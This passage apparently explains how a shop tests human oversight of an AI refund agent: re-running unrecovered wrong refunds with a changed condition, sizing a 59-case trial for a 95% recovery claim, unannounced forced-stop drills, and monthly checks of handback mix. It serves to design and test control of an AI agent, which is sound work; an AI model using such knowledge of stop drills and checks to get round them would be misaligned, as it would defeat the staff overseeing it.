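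Testers take the 15 wrong refunds that staff failed to recover and give them to other members of the team, with one condition changed. They recover nine when the screen shows the full payment log, and two more when they have an hour instead of 30 minutes. They can't recover the last four because the money has gone to someone who won't return it. The shop adds the log to the screen and delays large refunds by an hour so that staff can cancel them. To claim that the team now recovers at least 95% of wrong refunds, the shop needs 59 new cases without a failure, which takes a month at two cases a day.

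The shop tests forced stops separately, using states saved at random moments. At its busiest, the agent has 40 cases open at once. If the shop stops the agent then and puts new requests on hold, eight people who take six minutes per case need 30 minutes to clear the open cases, which leaves no margin. The manager checks this estimate with an unannounced drill on a quieter afternoon, and is ready to restart the agent if any case has waited 25 minutes. In the copied system, testers also let a refund go through but hide the confirmation, to see whether staff check that it went through before paying again.

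The shop repeats the main test whenever it changes the agent's model or gives it a new kind of case. New staff work through a set of saved cases before joining the team, and the manager repeats the drill if the agent's peak rises above 40 open cases. Someone also checks the mix of handbacks each month. If wrong refunds rose from 2% to 6% and untouched cases fell to 76%, coverage would drop only from 96% to 95%, but the expected loss per handback would nearly triple, from about $13 to $37.
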